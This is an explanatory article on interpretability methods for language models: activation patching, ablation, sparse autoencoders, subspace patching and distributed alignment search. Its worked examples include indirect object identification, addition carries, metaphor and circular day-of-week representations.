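# Subspace patching and circuit discovery in language models

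## Background: activation patching and single features

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Activation patching is one of its standard experiments on language models. An experimenter runs the model on one prompt, overwrites some of its internal numbers with those it produced on another prompt, and looks at how the output changes. Two further methods build on this experiment. Subspace patching overwrites only the part of an internal vector that lies along a few chosen directions. Circuit discovery is the search for the components, and the connections between them, that produce a given behaviour.

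### The model and the test sentence

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every later part of the model then adds its output to these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum for each token the residual stream.

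The parts come in layers, and a layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head reads from the vectors of some tokens and adds a result to the vector of another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network in its own right) works on each token's vector separately. Since both kinds write by addition, the residual stream at any depth is just the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last token into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. (A rescaling step before that matrix makes the sums a little less clean than this.)

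An activation, or state, is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position. If we rotated the residual-stream space and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. So there is no particular reason to expect a concept to correspond to a single coordinate of a residual-stream activation.

Much of this literature uses the same test case, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". Outputting the name that occurs only once solves the task. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's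 logit was higher by 3.56 on average. On a single prompt, a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. IOI is a toy task and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but the task has stayed in use. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, included IOI among its four tasks and ran it on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

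### One patch, step by step

Take two prompts that differ in a single word:

- "When Mary and John went to the store, **John** gave a drink to" (answer: Mary)
- "When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to" (answer: John)

The measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose it is 3.5 on the first prompt and −3.3 on the second. All the numbers in this example are invented.

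1. Run the first prompt and save (cache) the output of one attention head at the last token. This prompt is the source input, because it supplies the activation.
2. Run the second prompt, the base input, without interference. The logit difference is −3.3.
3. Run the base input again, but when the computation reaches the chosen head, overwrite its output with the saved one. All later layers then compute from the altered vector.
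4. Read off the new logit difference. Say it is −1.6.

The patch moved the logit difference by 1.7 of the 6.8 that separates the two prompts, so the recovered share is 1.7 / 6.8 = 25%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the same normalisation, in which 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the answer. Repeating the procedure for all 144 heads shows where the difference between the two prompts matters. Many papers call the two prompts "clean" and "corrupted", and either can be the source. Replacing the entire activation at a site, as here, is called whole-state patching.

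Activation patching only measures the effect of what differs between the two prompts. Whatever they share (the English language, the store, the fact that a name comes next) cancels out. This is a great strength of the method, but it's easy to forget. In the pair above, the right answer changes from Mary to John, but its position also changes, from first name to second. If the other prompt were "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", the answer would still change to John but would stay in first position, so a head that carries only the answer's position would show no effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several such variants for IOI, each of which traces a different property.

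The choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads patching finds. Wang and colleagues had identified three heads that copy the answer to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the repeated name, as in the pair above, patching missed most of these heads. When they corrupted the first two names instead, nearly every variant of the method found all three.

The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" has several advantages over the probability of "Mary". It is unaffected by heads that raise the logits of all names equally, and such heads are not what picks Mary over John. Components also add to the residual stream, and to a good approximation their contributions add up in the logits too, but not in the probabilities. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability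 can also hide components that work against the right answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted IOI runs, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and the probability metric missed a head known to push the answer down, which the logit difference detected. A third measure, KL divergence, compares the whole output distribution before and after patching, which picks up effects in both directions but also a lot of variation unrelated to the task.

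The logit difference can also mislead. If a patch breaks the model so that both names get the same logit, the difference is 0. With the invented numbers above, the recovered share is then 3.3 / 6.8, or 49%, even though nothing has recovered. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The example used denoising, which copies activations from the prompt with the wanted answer, "Mary", into the prompt without it. This tests whether the patched activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies activations from the second prompt into the first to see whether the model stops answering "Mary", which tests whether the original activations were necessary.

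The two tests, restoring a component and breaking it, can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both, breaking either one ruins the output, but restoring A alone doesn't fix it because B still carries the wrong information. If either one is enough, restoring either works and breaking either does nothing. An experimenter who patches one component at a time, in only one direction, will miss one of these arrangements. Wang and colleagues found a case of the second arrangement in GPT-2 small. When they removed all three main name-copying heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads copied the name instead.

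A component can also be "sufficient" to restore an output while depending on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but only because the neuron's saved value already depends on what the head copied.

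### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution and puts something uninformative in its place. There are three common choices of replacement.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Zero isn't a neutral value for a component whose output is normally close to some other value, and later layers may depend on that usual value. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a pruned model had to keep more of its components to perform well under zero ablation.

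Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This erases information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, the replacement would still have carried the information that one name appears twice, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task.

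Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. If the two prompts are a matched pair, this is the breaking direction of activation patching.

Researchers still use different replacement values for ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments, acknowledges that zero is arbitrary, and repeats the experiments with mean ablation as a check. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds another option, a constant chosen to reduce the model's performance as little as possible.

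An unnatural replacement may disturb the mechanism under study, and Zhang and Nanda give some evidence that it can. On normal IOI prompts, the name-copying heads place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Adding random noise to the repeated name, an older way of corrupting a prompt, left the attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. A matched prompt only exchanges the roles of the names. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that control this attention. The logit difference recovered completely with matched prompts, but only about halfway with noise. Activations from a real, closely matched prompt are the safer replacement, at least when the experimenter copies them whole.

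### Features as directions

Patching a whole activation can transfer several pieces of information at once. Wang and colleagues found that one group of heads in GPT-2 small passes on both which name is repeated and where that name first appeared. Patching the output of such a head transfers both, so separating them requires patching only part of the vector.

Researchers usually assume that a model represents each feature, a property of the input, as a direction in activation space. An activation is then a weighted sum of these directions, and each weight gives the strength of one feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the case for this view, but they concede that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily and consider three definitions without committing to any.

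A vector of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. A network that tolerates a little overlap can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition. One of Elhage and colleagues' toy networks had five features to represent in two dimensions. It represented only the two most important features when the features were often active together, but all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

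Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 shows up as 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour, even when the neighbouring features are absent. A network can tolerate this interference if features are seldom active together and its nonlinear steps filter out small values. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate regime in which features overlap and the network still leaves some of them out. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far findings from toy networks carry over to real language models.

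Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to recover the overlapping directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained them on the activations of small models called Pythia. An SAE takes an activation x and computes a list of non-negative coefficients, c = ReLU(Mx + b), where M and b are learned and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions:

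x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty, α times the sum of the coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, so each activation is a sum of only a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Intervening on a latent is one way to investigate whether it matches a feature the model uses. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active on apostrophes. Removing it from the residual stream mainly lowered the logit of "s", which is roughly the effect we would expect if the latent matched such a feature.

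To patch a single latent, one computes its coefficient on the source input and on the base input, and adds the difference, times the latent's direction, to the base activation:

x′ = x + (c_source − c_base) f

If the coefficient is 0.5 on the base input and 4.5 on the source input, the patch adds 4f. The rest of the activation is unchanged, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Ablating the latent means subtracting c_base f. Patching a direction v that doesn't come from an SAE works the same way, except that the coefficient is the dot product of the activation with v, scaled to length 1. Patching several directions at once requires only a small extension of the formula.

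An SAE's learned offset b and ReLU can filter out faint interference, which a dot product can't do. In the pentagon, patching along one direction also carries over 0.31 of any difference in a neighbouring feature. So even a patch along exactly the right direction may change more than one feature.

The evidence is mixed on whether SAE latents are good units of analysis. Cunningham and colleagues changed the indirect object in IOI sentences and patched growing sets of latents in Pythia-410M. They needed fewer latents than principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to bring the model's output equally close to its output on the changed sentence. But this was one comparison, averaged over 50 examples. Mueller and colleagues ran wider tests and found that SAE latents did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation at locating the variables a task depends on. They describe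 the right unit of analysis as "hotly debated".

Patching a single feature therefore does not show whether a single direction is the right unit, or whether the model spreads what it computes over several directions that can only be interpreted together. It also does not show which components write that information into the residual stream and which ones read it.

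## How subspace patching works

Subspace patching extends the one-direction patch to several directions at once. Let h_b and h_s be the activations at one site on the base input and the source input. Let P be a matrix whose k columns are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another (orthonormal, for short). The patched state is

h′ = h_b + P Pᵀ (h_s − h_b)

The term in brackets is the difference between the two runs' states. Multiplying it by Pᵀ gives k numbers, its dot products with the k directions. Multiplying those numbers by P gives a full-length vector, the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. Adding that part to h_b gives a state that matches the source inside the subspace and the base outside it.

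One-direction patching and whole-state patching are the two extremes of subspace patching. In the first, P has a single column v, and the formula reduces to h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b) v. In the second, P has as many columns as the activation has coordinates, so P Pᵀ is the identity matrix and h′ is h_s. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching individual neurons is also a special case, with coordinate axes as the columns of P.

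Any k orthonormal directions that span the same subspace give the same P Pᵀ, and therefore the same patch, so the individual columns of P have no meaning of their own.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation is (1, 0, 2) on the base input and (3, 4, 5) on the source input. The difference is (2, 4, 3).

If the columns of P are the first two axes, the patch copies the first two coordinates from the source and keeps the third, which gives (3, 4, 2).

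The single direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) lies in the same plane. Its dot product with the difference is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4, so patching along v adds 4.4v, or (2.64, 3.52, 0). The result is (3.64, 3.52, 2).

The patched state's first coordinate is 3.64, above the source's 3, because the patch changes the state only along v, which mixes the first two coordinates. Along v, the patch moves the state from the base's value of 0.6 to the source's value of 5. Along the other direction in the plane of those two coordinates, (0.8, −0.6, 0), the state keeps the base's value of 0.8, although the source has 0 there. Neither run produced this combination. Patching the whole plane removes this mismatch but still joins the source's first two coordinates to the base's third. Grant and colleagues show that such hybrids can fall outside the states a network normally produces, which can make a patch's effect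 misleading.

### Choosing directions without running the patch

The formula leaves open where P comes from. Several methods use only recorded activations.

The simplest way to choose a subspace is to take the difference of class means. For example, to find a direction that represents whether a sentence is metaphorical, an experimenter averages the activations over metaphorical sentences, subtracts the average over literal ones, and rescales the result to length 1. Two classes give a single direction, while the differences between the means of more classes span a larger subspace.

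A linear probe is a classifier, such as logistic regression, that predicts the class from the activation. Its weight vector can serve as the direction. This can differ from the mean difference, because the probe's training rewards any separation of the classes, whether or not later layers use the information that separates them. In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) compared the two by adding each direction to a model's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences with metaphorical adjectives, the mean difference shifted the model's answers 23% of the way to the opposite class when starting from one class and 47% when starting from the other. The probe's direction shifted them 4% and 5%. In the two Gemma models they tried, the probe's direction more often had the larger effect, so neither direction was consistently stronger across models.

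The first k principal components, the directions of greatest variance, can also form P, and finding them doesn't require labels. However, these directions may not be relevant, and a variable that the model uses may account for very little of the total variance.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) also works without labels, but divides the entire space into perpendicular subspaces at once. Its method, neighbour distance minimisation, relies on the idea that many features exclude each other. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token. Suppose three mutually exclusive features occupy the x–y plane and two others occupy the z axis. Each activation is then a sum of one feature from each group. The activations' projections onto the x–y plane all fall on three lines, so every point has a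 near neighbour. Their projections onto the x–z plane, which mixes the groups, spread over the whole plane, so neighbours are further apart.

The method rotates the activations, splits the coordinates into blocks, and finds each activation's nearest neighbour separately within each block. It then adjusts the rotation to minimise the average distance between neighbours. The blocks start small and equal in size. When two blocks still share a lot of information during training, the method merges them.

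In a toy model with 40 features in 12 dimensions, split into two exclusive groups, the method recovered the groups almost perfectly. In GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn tested five pieces of information from known circuits, patching one subspace at a time to see whether the effect was concentrated in a single subspace. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 when one subspace has all of it. Their partition averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best of five baselines and 0.21 for a random rotation. This is a good result for a method that isn't given the task. But concentration is a limited test, since a patch can have a large effect in one subspace without changing the output as a particular hypothesis predicts.

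### Causal abstraction

Testing such a prediction requires a precise hypothesis about what the network computes. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. The algorithm is a causal model, a set of named variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An alignment pairs each variable with some part of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines the algorithm as an abstraction of the network, under a given alignment, if intervening on the network always has the same result as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

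Mueller and colleagues give an example with two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that the language model carries the one, so the causal model has a variable for the carry. The base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47. The carry is 1 in the base, because 7 + 5 = 12, and 0 in the source. Computing the base sum with the source's carry leaves the last digit at 2 but lowers the tens digit from 4 to 3, so the predicted output is 32, which is the answer to neither sum. If patching a subspace makes the language model output 32, that is evidence that the subspace holds the carry. Transferring the source's whole answer would produce 77 instead.

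*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order of work "what-then-where", because the experimenter first proposes what the network computes and then looks for where it computes it. Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show why a variable may not have its own neurons, which would make the search harder.

The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons, whose values are the input pair rotated by 20 degrees. It then adds the two values, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. The obvious algorithm has one variable for each input.

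If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), swapping in the source's first variable gives the algorithm two true inputs, so it predicts "true". The neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94 on the base input, and the first neuron has the value 0.60 on the source input. If we copy that neuron across, the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false", so the prediction fails. If we instead patch along the direction (0.94, 0.34), the hidden state becomes (0.60, 1.28) and the network computes 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which is "true". The network implements the algorithm, but along axes rotated relative to its neurons.

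### Distributed alignment search

In the tiny network we could work out the right rotation from the weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds it by gradient descent:

1. Write down a causal model and choose the variable to look for.
2. Choose a site (a layer and token position) and a number of dimensions k.
3. Collect pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the causal model on the base input with the variable set to its source value, and record the output y*.
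4. Start with arbitrary orthonormal directions P. Run the language model on each base input with the subspace patched from the source, and compare its output with y*.
5. Adjust P to make y* more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed.
6. Stop training and test P on new pairs.

In the usual case, the loss in steps 4 and 5 is the average negative log probability of the predicted output:

L(P) = −(1/N) Σ log p(y* | base input, patched state h′)

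An output y* with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.9 contributes 0.11.

The original formulation rotates the entire activation, swaps the first k rotated coordinates, and rotates back, which is equivalent to patching with P. It extends easily to several variables by giving each its own block of rotated coordinates and its own source input. Grant and colleagues describe a version that replaces the rotation with any invertible matrix, so the parts needn't be perpendicular and the simple formula with P Pᵀ no longer applies. A nonlinear map is also possible, but it makes the search so flexible that a good score may mean very little.

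The choice of input pairs determines which hypotheses the training can distinguish. One of Mueller and colleagues' hypotheses about multiple-choice questions is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. If all questions used the letters A to D, patching a subspace that holds the position would give the same results as patching one that holds the letter, so some of their source inputs change both the position and the letters. For example, if the base choices are labeled A to D and the source's right answer is second and labeled Q, patching the position should produce B, but patching the letter should produce Q.

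### Interchange intervention accuracy

The score in step 6 is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted output. A score of 1 for every variable, over all possible inputs, would mean that interventions on the algorithm and on the network always agree. In practice, researchers measure IIA on a sample of inputs, and a score below 1 needs a baseline for comparison.

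The baseline for a patching score is seldom zero. In Mueller and colleagues' addition task, half of the pairs are random. The output should change in only about half of the random pairs but in all of the others, so a patch that did nothing would score about 25%. At its best layer, DAS scored 35% in Gemma 2 2B and 65% in Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues call the Gemma result chance level and see only faint signs of success in Llama. They can't tell whether the models have no carry variable or store it in a form that no linear subspace captures.

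The model's mistakes also limit the score, because it can hardly follow the algorithm on inputs it gets wrong. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by dropping pairs on which the model answers either prompt incorrectly, so they learn nothing about its errors.

DAS did best in their comparison on RAVEL, a benchmark in which a patch has to change one attribute of an entity and leave its other attributes alone. When the attribute was a city's continent, DAS averaged 75% across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Masks trained to select from fixed directions reached 68% with plain coordinates and 62% with principal components. We would expect roughly this result, because DAS is the only one of these methods that trains the directions themselves to produce the predicted outputs.

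The first DAS results, from 2023, came from small models that Geiger and colleagues had each trained or fine-tuned for one task. One network received four objects, A, B, C and D, and had to output whether "A equals B" and "C equals D" had the same truth value. DAS found subspaces for the two equality judgements with an IIA of 1.00 on the training pairs, whereas no alignment to groups of neurons scored above 0.73. In BERT, an early language model, DAS also reached 1.00 for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal".

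Geiger and colleagues then applied a second rotation within these subspaces. The BERT subspace split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words (IIA 0.97 to 0.98). It therefore held information that later layers could use to judge entailment, rather than the judgement itself. The same test on the equality subspace stayed at chance. A perfect IIA alone doesn't show whether a subspace holds a judgement or the information needed to make it.

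### Learning the size and the position

DAS requires the experimenter to fix k in advance. For an activation with 1,024 coordinates, an exhaustive search would mean 1,024 training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this search with Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight m between 0 and 1, and the patched coordinate is (1 − m) times the base value plus m times the source value. For a single variable, the weight of coordinate i is roughly

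m_i = sigmoid((b − i) / β)

where sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, b is a trainable boundary, and β sets how sharp the boundary is. With b = 100 and β = 10, coordinate 80 has a weight of 0.88 and coordinate 120 a weight of 0.12. Training gradually lowers β until nearly all weights are close to 0 or 1. For the final test, the weights are exactly 0 or 1, so the patch is an ordinary subspace patch again.

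In 2023, Wu and colleagues used this method on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model much larger than the models it had been used on before. They gave Alpaca instructions of the form "say yes only if it costs between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars" and wrote four causal models. All four solve the task perfectly, so behaviour alone couldn't distinguish them. Two check whether the amount is above the lower limit, and one of these also checks the upper limit. Their IIA matched or exceeded Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85, against about 0.50 for a random rotation. The other two, which use the midpoint of the range or treat the range as a single unit, peaked around 0.72 with a baseline of 0.60. These results are the best of three training runs, but the gap between the two pairs is wide.

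With Boundless DAS, the experimenter still has to choose the layer and token position. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of token. It trains a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces settings for another procedure. The hypernetwork takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's activations on both prompts, and outputs which tokens to patch and which subspace to use.

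In Llama 3 8B, with a subspace of 128 out of 4,096 dimensions, HyperDAS averaged 84.7 on RAVEL. A version of DAS that always patches the last token of the entity's name averaged 76.0. The score is the mean of two percentages, how often the patch changes the attribute when it should and how often it leaves the attribute unchanged when it should. Training HyperDAS on one attribute took about 2.4 times as much computation as training that version of DAS.

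Some of the gain may have little to do with where the model stores the attribute. HyperDAS often chose different tokens in the same prompt depending on whether the prompt was the base or the source. Sun and colleagues reason that if a concept has a location, reading and overwriting it should both happen there. When they trained a variant to treat base and source prompts alike, the average fell to 76.9, barely above the older method. They acknowledge that a powerful search can inject information into a model instead of finding what is already there.

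### The whole procedure in a recent study

Li and colleagues' 2026 work on metaphor shows how these steps fit together. They gave models four labelled examples in the prompt, then asked them to label short sentences as "literal" or "metaphoric". A typical pair is "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry".

They began by patching the whole state at every layer and token. This had strong effects in three places: the word that differs between the sentences, the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and the end of the sentence, especially the full stop. The first two are unsurprising. The full stop is identical in both prompts, so its state can differ only through information the model has moved there from earlier words. They chose the full stop as the site and used the patching results to select a layer for each model, layer 11 in Llama 3.1 8B.

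Next they trained P, with 16 or 32 columns, at that site for 1,000 steps. The steps alternated between turning metaphorical sentences literal and the reverse. The loss was the original label's logit minus the opposite label's. On held-out sentences, the IIA was 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, and across seven models it ranged from 0.64 (Llama 3.1 70B) to 0.84 (Qwen 2.5 72B).

This is a weaker test than the addition example for two reasons. First, their formula inserts the average activation of the target class rather than the activation of one source sentence, so it tests movement between two class averages. Second, every pair requires the label to change, so the test doesn't show whether the patch leaves the output alone when it should. A subspace that only stored the upcoming answer, "literal" or "metaphoric", could therefore score just as well as one that represents metaphor.

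The experiments included some checks for generality. The sentences came from eight domains, such as temperature and taste, and in Llama 3.1 8B a subspace trained on all eight beat single-domain subspaces in every domain. The shared subspace had more training data, but in Gemma 2 9B it still did better in six of the eight domains when the amounts of data were equal.

In a harder test, Li and colleagues asked the models to explain an adjective's meaning in free text and inserted the same subspace values while the models wrote. To get a sizeable effect, they had to multiply the change by five. This pushes the activation far beyond the class average, so it is no longer patching in the strict sense. Even then, in Llama 3.1 8B, it turned 34% of literal explanations metaphorical and 9% of metaphorical ones literal. Using the difference between class means at the same strength changed 44% and 3%,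 respectively. The subspace clearly affects more than the label, but Li and colleagues say it may be specific to the classification task and the model may use another representation of metaphor when it writes.

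## What a subspace captures that a single feature does not

The free-text test on metaphor showed that a subspace doesn't always have a larger effect than a single direction. Extra dimensions matter when a property itself takes up several dimensions, when an SAE spreads it over many latents, or when later layers respond to a combination of directions that have little effect separately.

### Days of the week on a circle

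Monday follows Sunday, but a line that runs from Monday to Sunday puts them at opposite ends. A circle, which needs two dimensions, keeps every day next to its neighbours.

If Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and the other days follow at steps of 51.4 degrees, then Thursday, three steps on, is at (−0.90, 0.43). In this example, the base input mentions Monday and the source input mentions Thursday.

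- Patching only the first coordinate gives (−0.90, 0). This point is inside the circle, exactly halfway between Thursday and Friday, which share the same first coordinate.
- Patching only the second gives (1, 0.43), which is outside the circle and still closer to Monday than to any other day.
- Patching both gives Thursday.

Better axes wouldn't solve this. For any one pair of days, patching along the straight line between them works perfectly. But if we use the line from Monday to Thursday to patch Friday into Tuesday, which is also a shift of three days, we get (−0.56, 1.05). This point is again outside the circle, and the nearest day is Wednesday, not Friday. A single direction could therefore score perfectly on one pair of days and fail on the rest.

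Language models seem to arrange days of the week in a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations on 420 short sentences that each gave a time and a day. The activations formed a circle along the main principal components. Years formed a helix, and colours formed a curved bowl with hue running around it. When they moved an activation in small steps from the average for one day to the average for the next, the probabilities of the day names changed smoothly. The steps followed straight lines and used enough principal components to cover 90% of the variance, so the test is better evidence that the model uses several dimensions than that it uses an exact circle.

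In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) found similar rings for days and months in another model, Mistral 7B. Moving an activation around a ring changed which day or month the model predicted.

### How many latents one circle takes

An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it can add latents but not subtract them. Three latents pointing 120 degrees apart are still enough to reconstruct every point on a circle, as long as two can be active at once. If only one could be active at a time, it would take 63 latents to reconstruct every point to within 5% of the radius.

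Real SAEs usually activate dozens of latents at once, so they don't have to split a circle this finely. But training can reward them for doing so. Suppose an SAE has four latents, one along each half of the two axes. To reconstruct the point at 45 degrees, it needs two coefficients of 0.71, which sum to 1.41. A fifth latent pointing straight at that point needs a single coefficient of 1. Since the usual penalty is proportional to the sum of the coefficients, the fifth latent lowers the loss, even though the first four could already reconstruct every point on the circle. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this for a feature spread evenly over a sphere in two or more dimensions. If the SAE starts with one latent per dimension, at right angles, and the penalty is not too large, adding any new direction in the same subspace lowers the best achievable loss. The proof doesn't cover SAEs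 that cap the number of active latents instead of penalising their coefficients.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added latents, until there were dozens. For a feature that is either present or absent, a second latent does not lower the loss further.

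This could leave fewer latents for other features. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of sharing out N latents so as to minimise

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and each feature's loss falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, ten times as many latents find only 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, a single common feature of this kind took so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them found only 3 million features. However, when the training points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs did not keep splitting the feature. Michaud and colleagues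 could not determine which case is closer to real language models.

Measurements on real models show a lot of splitting. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 SAE latents that responded to month names. The 12 largest contributors accounted for only 28% of the total activation, so patching any one of them would leave most of the representation unchanged.

A proposed alternative called SASA replaces single latents with groups. Each group has its own small subspace, and only the groups with the largest responses are active. Eight groups responded to month names, and two of them made up 67% of the total response. Within one group, the averages for the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order. Comparing 77 with these 8 groups overstates the saving, because each group contains several directions.

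The number of latents an SAE uses to represent a feature can depend heavily on how many it may activate. Dalili and Mahdavi created artificial activations containing a 16-dimensional feature and counted the latents that made up 90% of the SAE's contribution to the feature's subspace. The count rose from about 32 to about 647 when they lowered the limit on active latents from 64 to 32, and the reconstruction got worse. For a four-dimensional feature, the count stayed near 8.

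Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curved shape. It captures the shape if a small, fixed set of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, reconstructs every point. It shatters the shape if different latents cover different stretches of it. Dilution is the intermediate case, where many overlapping latents are active and no small set is enough. They trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. On average across shapes and SAE types, the reconstruction kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied. Some of the latents for years responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others carried information about the decade.

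Changing one such latent can push the state off the curve, just as patching one coordinate does on the circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why attempts to control a model through single latents often fail. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

One response is to group latents after training. Two latents that cover different parts of a circle can point in very different directions, so grouping them by similarity of direction can fail. Bhalla and colleagues instead recorded which latents were active together and fitted a statistical model with a coupling for every pair. The coupling is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, and a strong coupling of either sign suggests they belong to the same shape. With three latents each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the groups clearly,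 while similarity of direction did not. Applied without labels, the method also found a group related to measurement error in scientific text. But many latents respond to a mixture of things, and Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround.

### Directions that work together

Patching two perpendicular directions together often changes a model's output by a different amount than the sum of their separate effects, because later layers are nonlinear. For example, suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where a and b are the patched state's coordinates along the two directions. Both coordinates are 0 on the base input and 1 on the source input. Patching both directions together raises the neuron from 0 to 0.5, but patching either one alone leaves it at 0, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time would discard both.

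In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly compare a subspace with one of its own directions. They studied Qwen3-8B, which has two modes. In thinking mode, it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In non-thinking mode, the prompt contains an empty reasoning block and the model answers without this separate stage. They trained the model only in non-thinking mode, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Its accuracy in that mode rose from 0.19 to 0.41 on 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They suspected that most of the gain came from reactivating abilities the model already had in thinking mode.

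To find directions that separate the two modes, they had the original model answer 128 training questions without thinking, then fed it the same answers under each type of prompt. At every layer, the first direction was the average difference between the two sets of activations. Seven more captured the largest remaining differences between individual tokens. These eight directions form the "think subspace".

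The patch used the standard formula, but the base and source runs came from different models processing the same text. While the trained model generated an answer, the original model processed the same tokens. The patch replaced the trained model's values inside the chosen subspace with the original model's, at every token and in all but the last of the 36 layers. Two attempts per problem gave 180 answers in each condition. The counts below are calculated from the reported accuracies.

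| Directions patched at each layer | Correct answers out of 180 | Share of the gain removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained model) | 74 | – |
| Think subspace, 8 dimensions | 44 | 75% |
| Average difference, 1 dimension | 65 | 22% |
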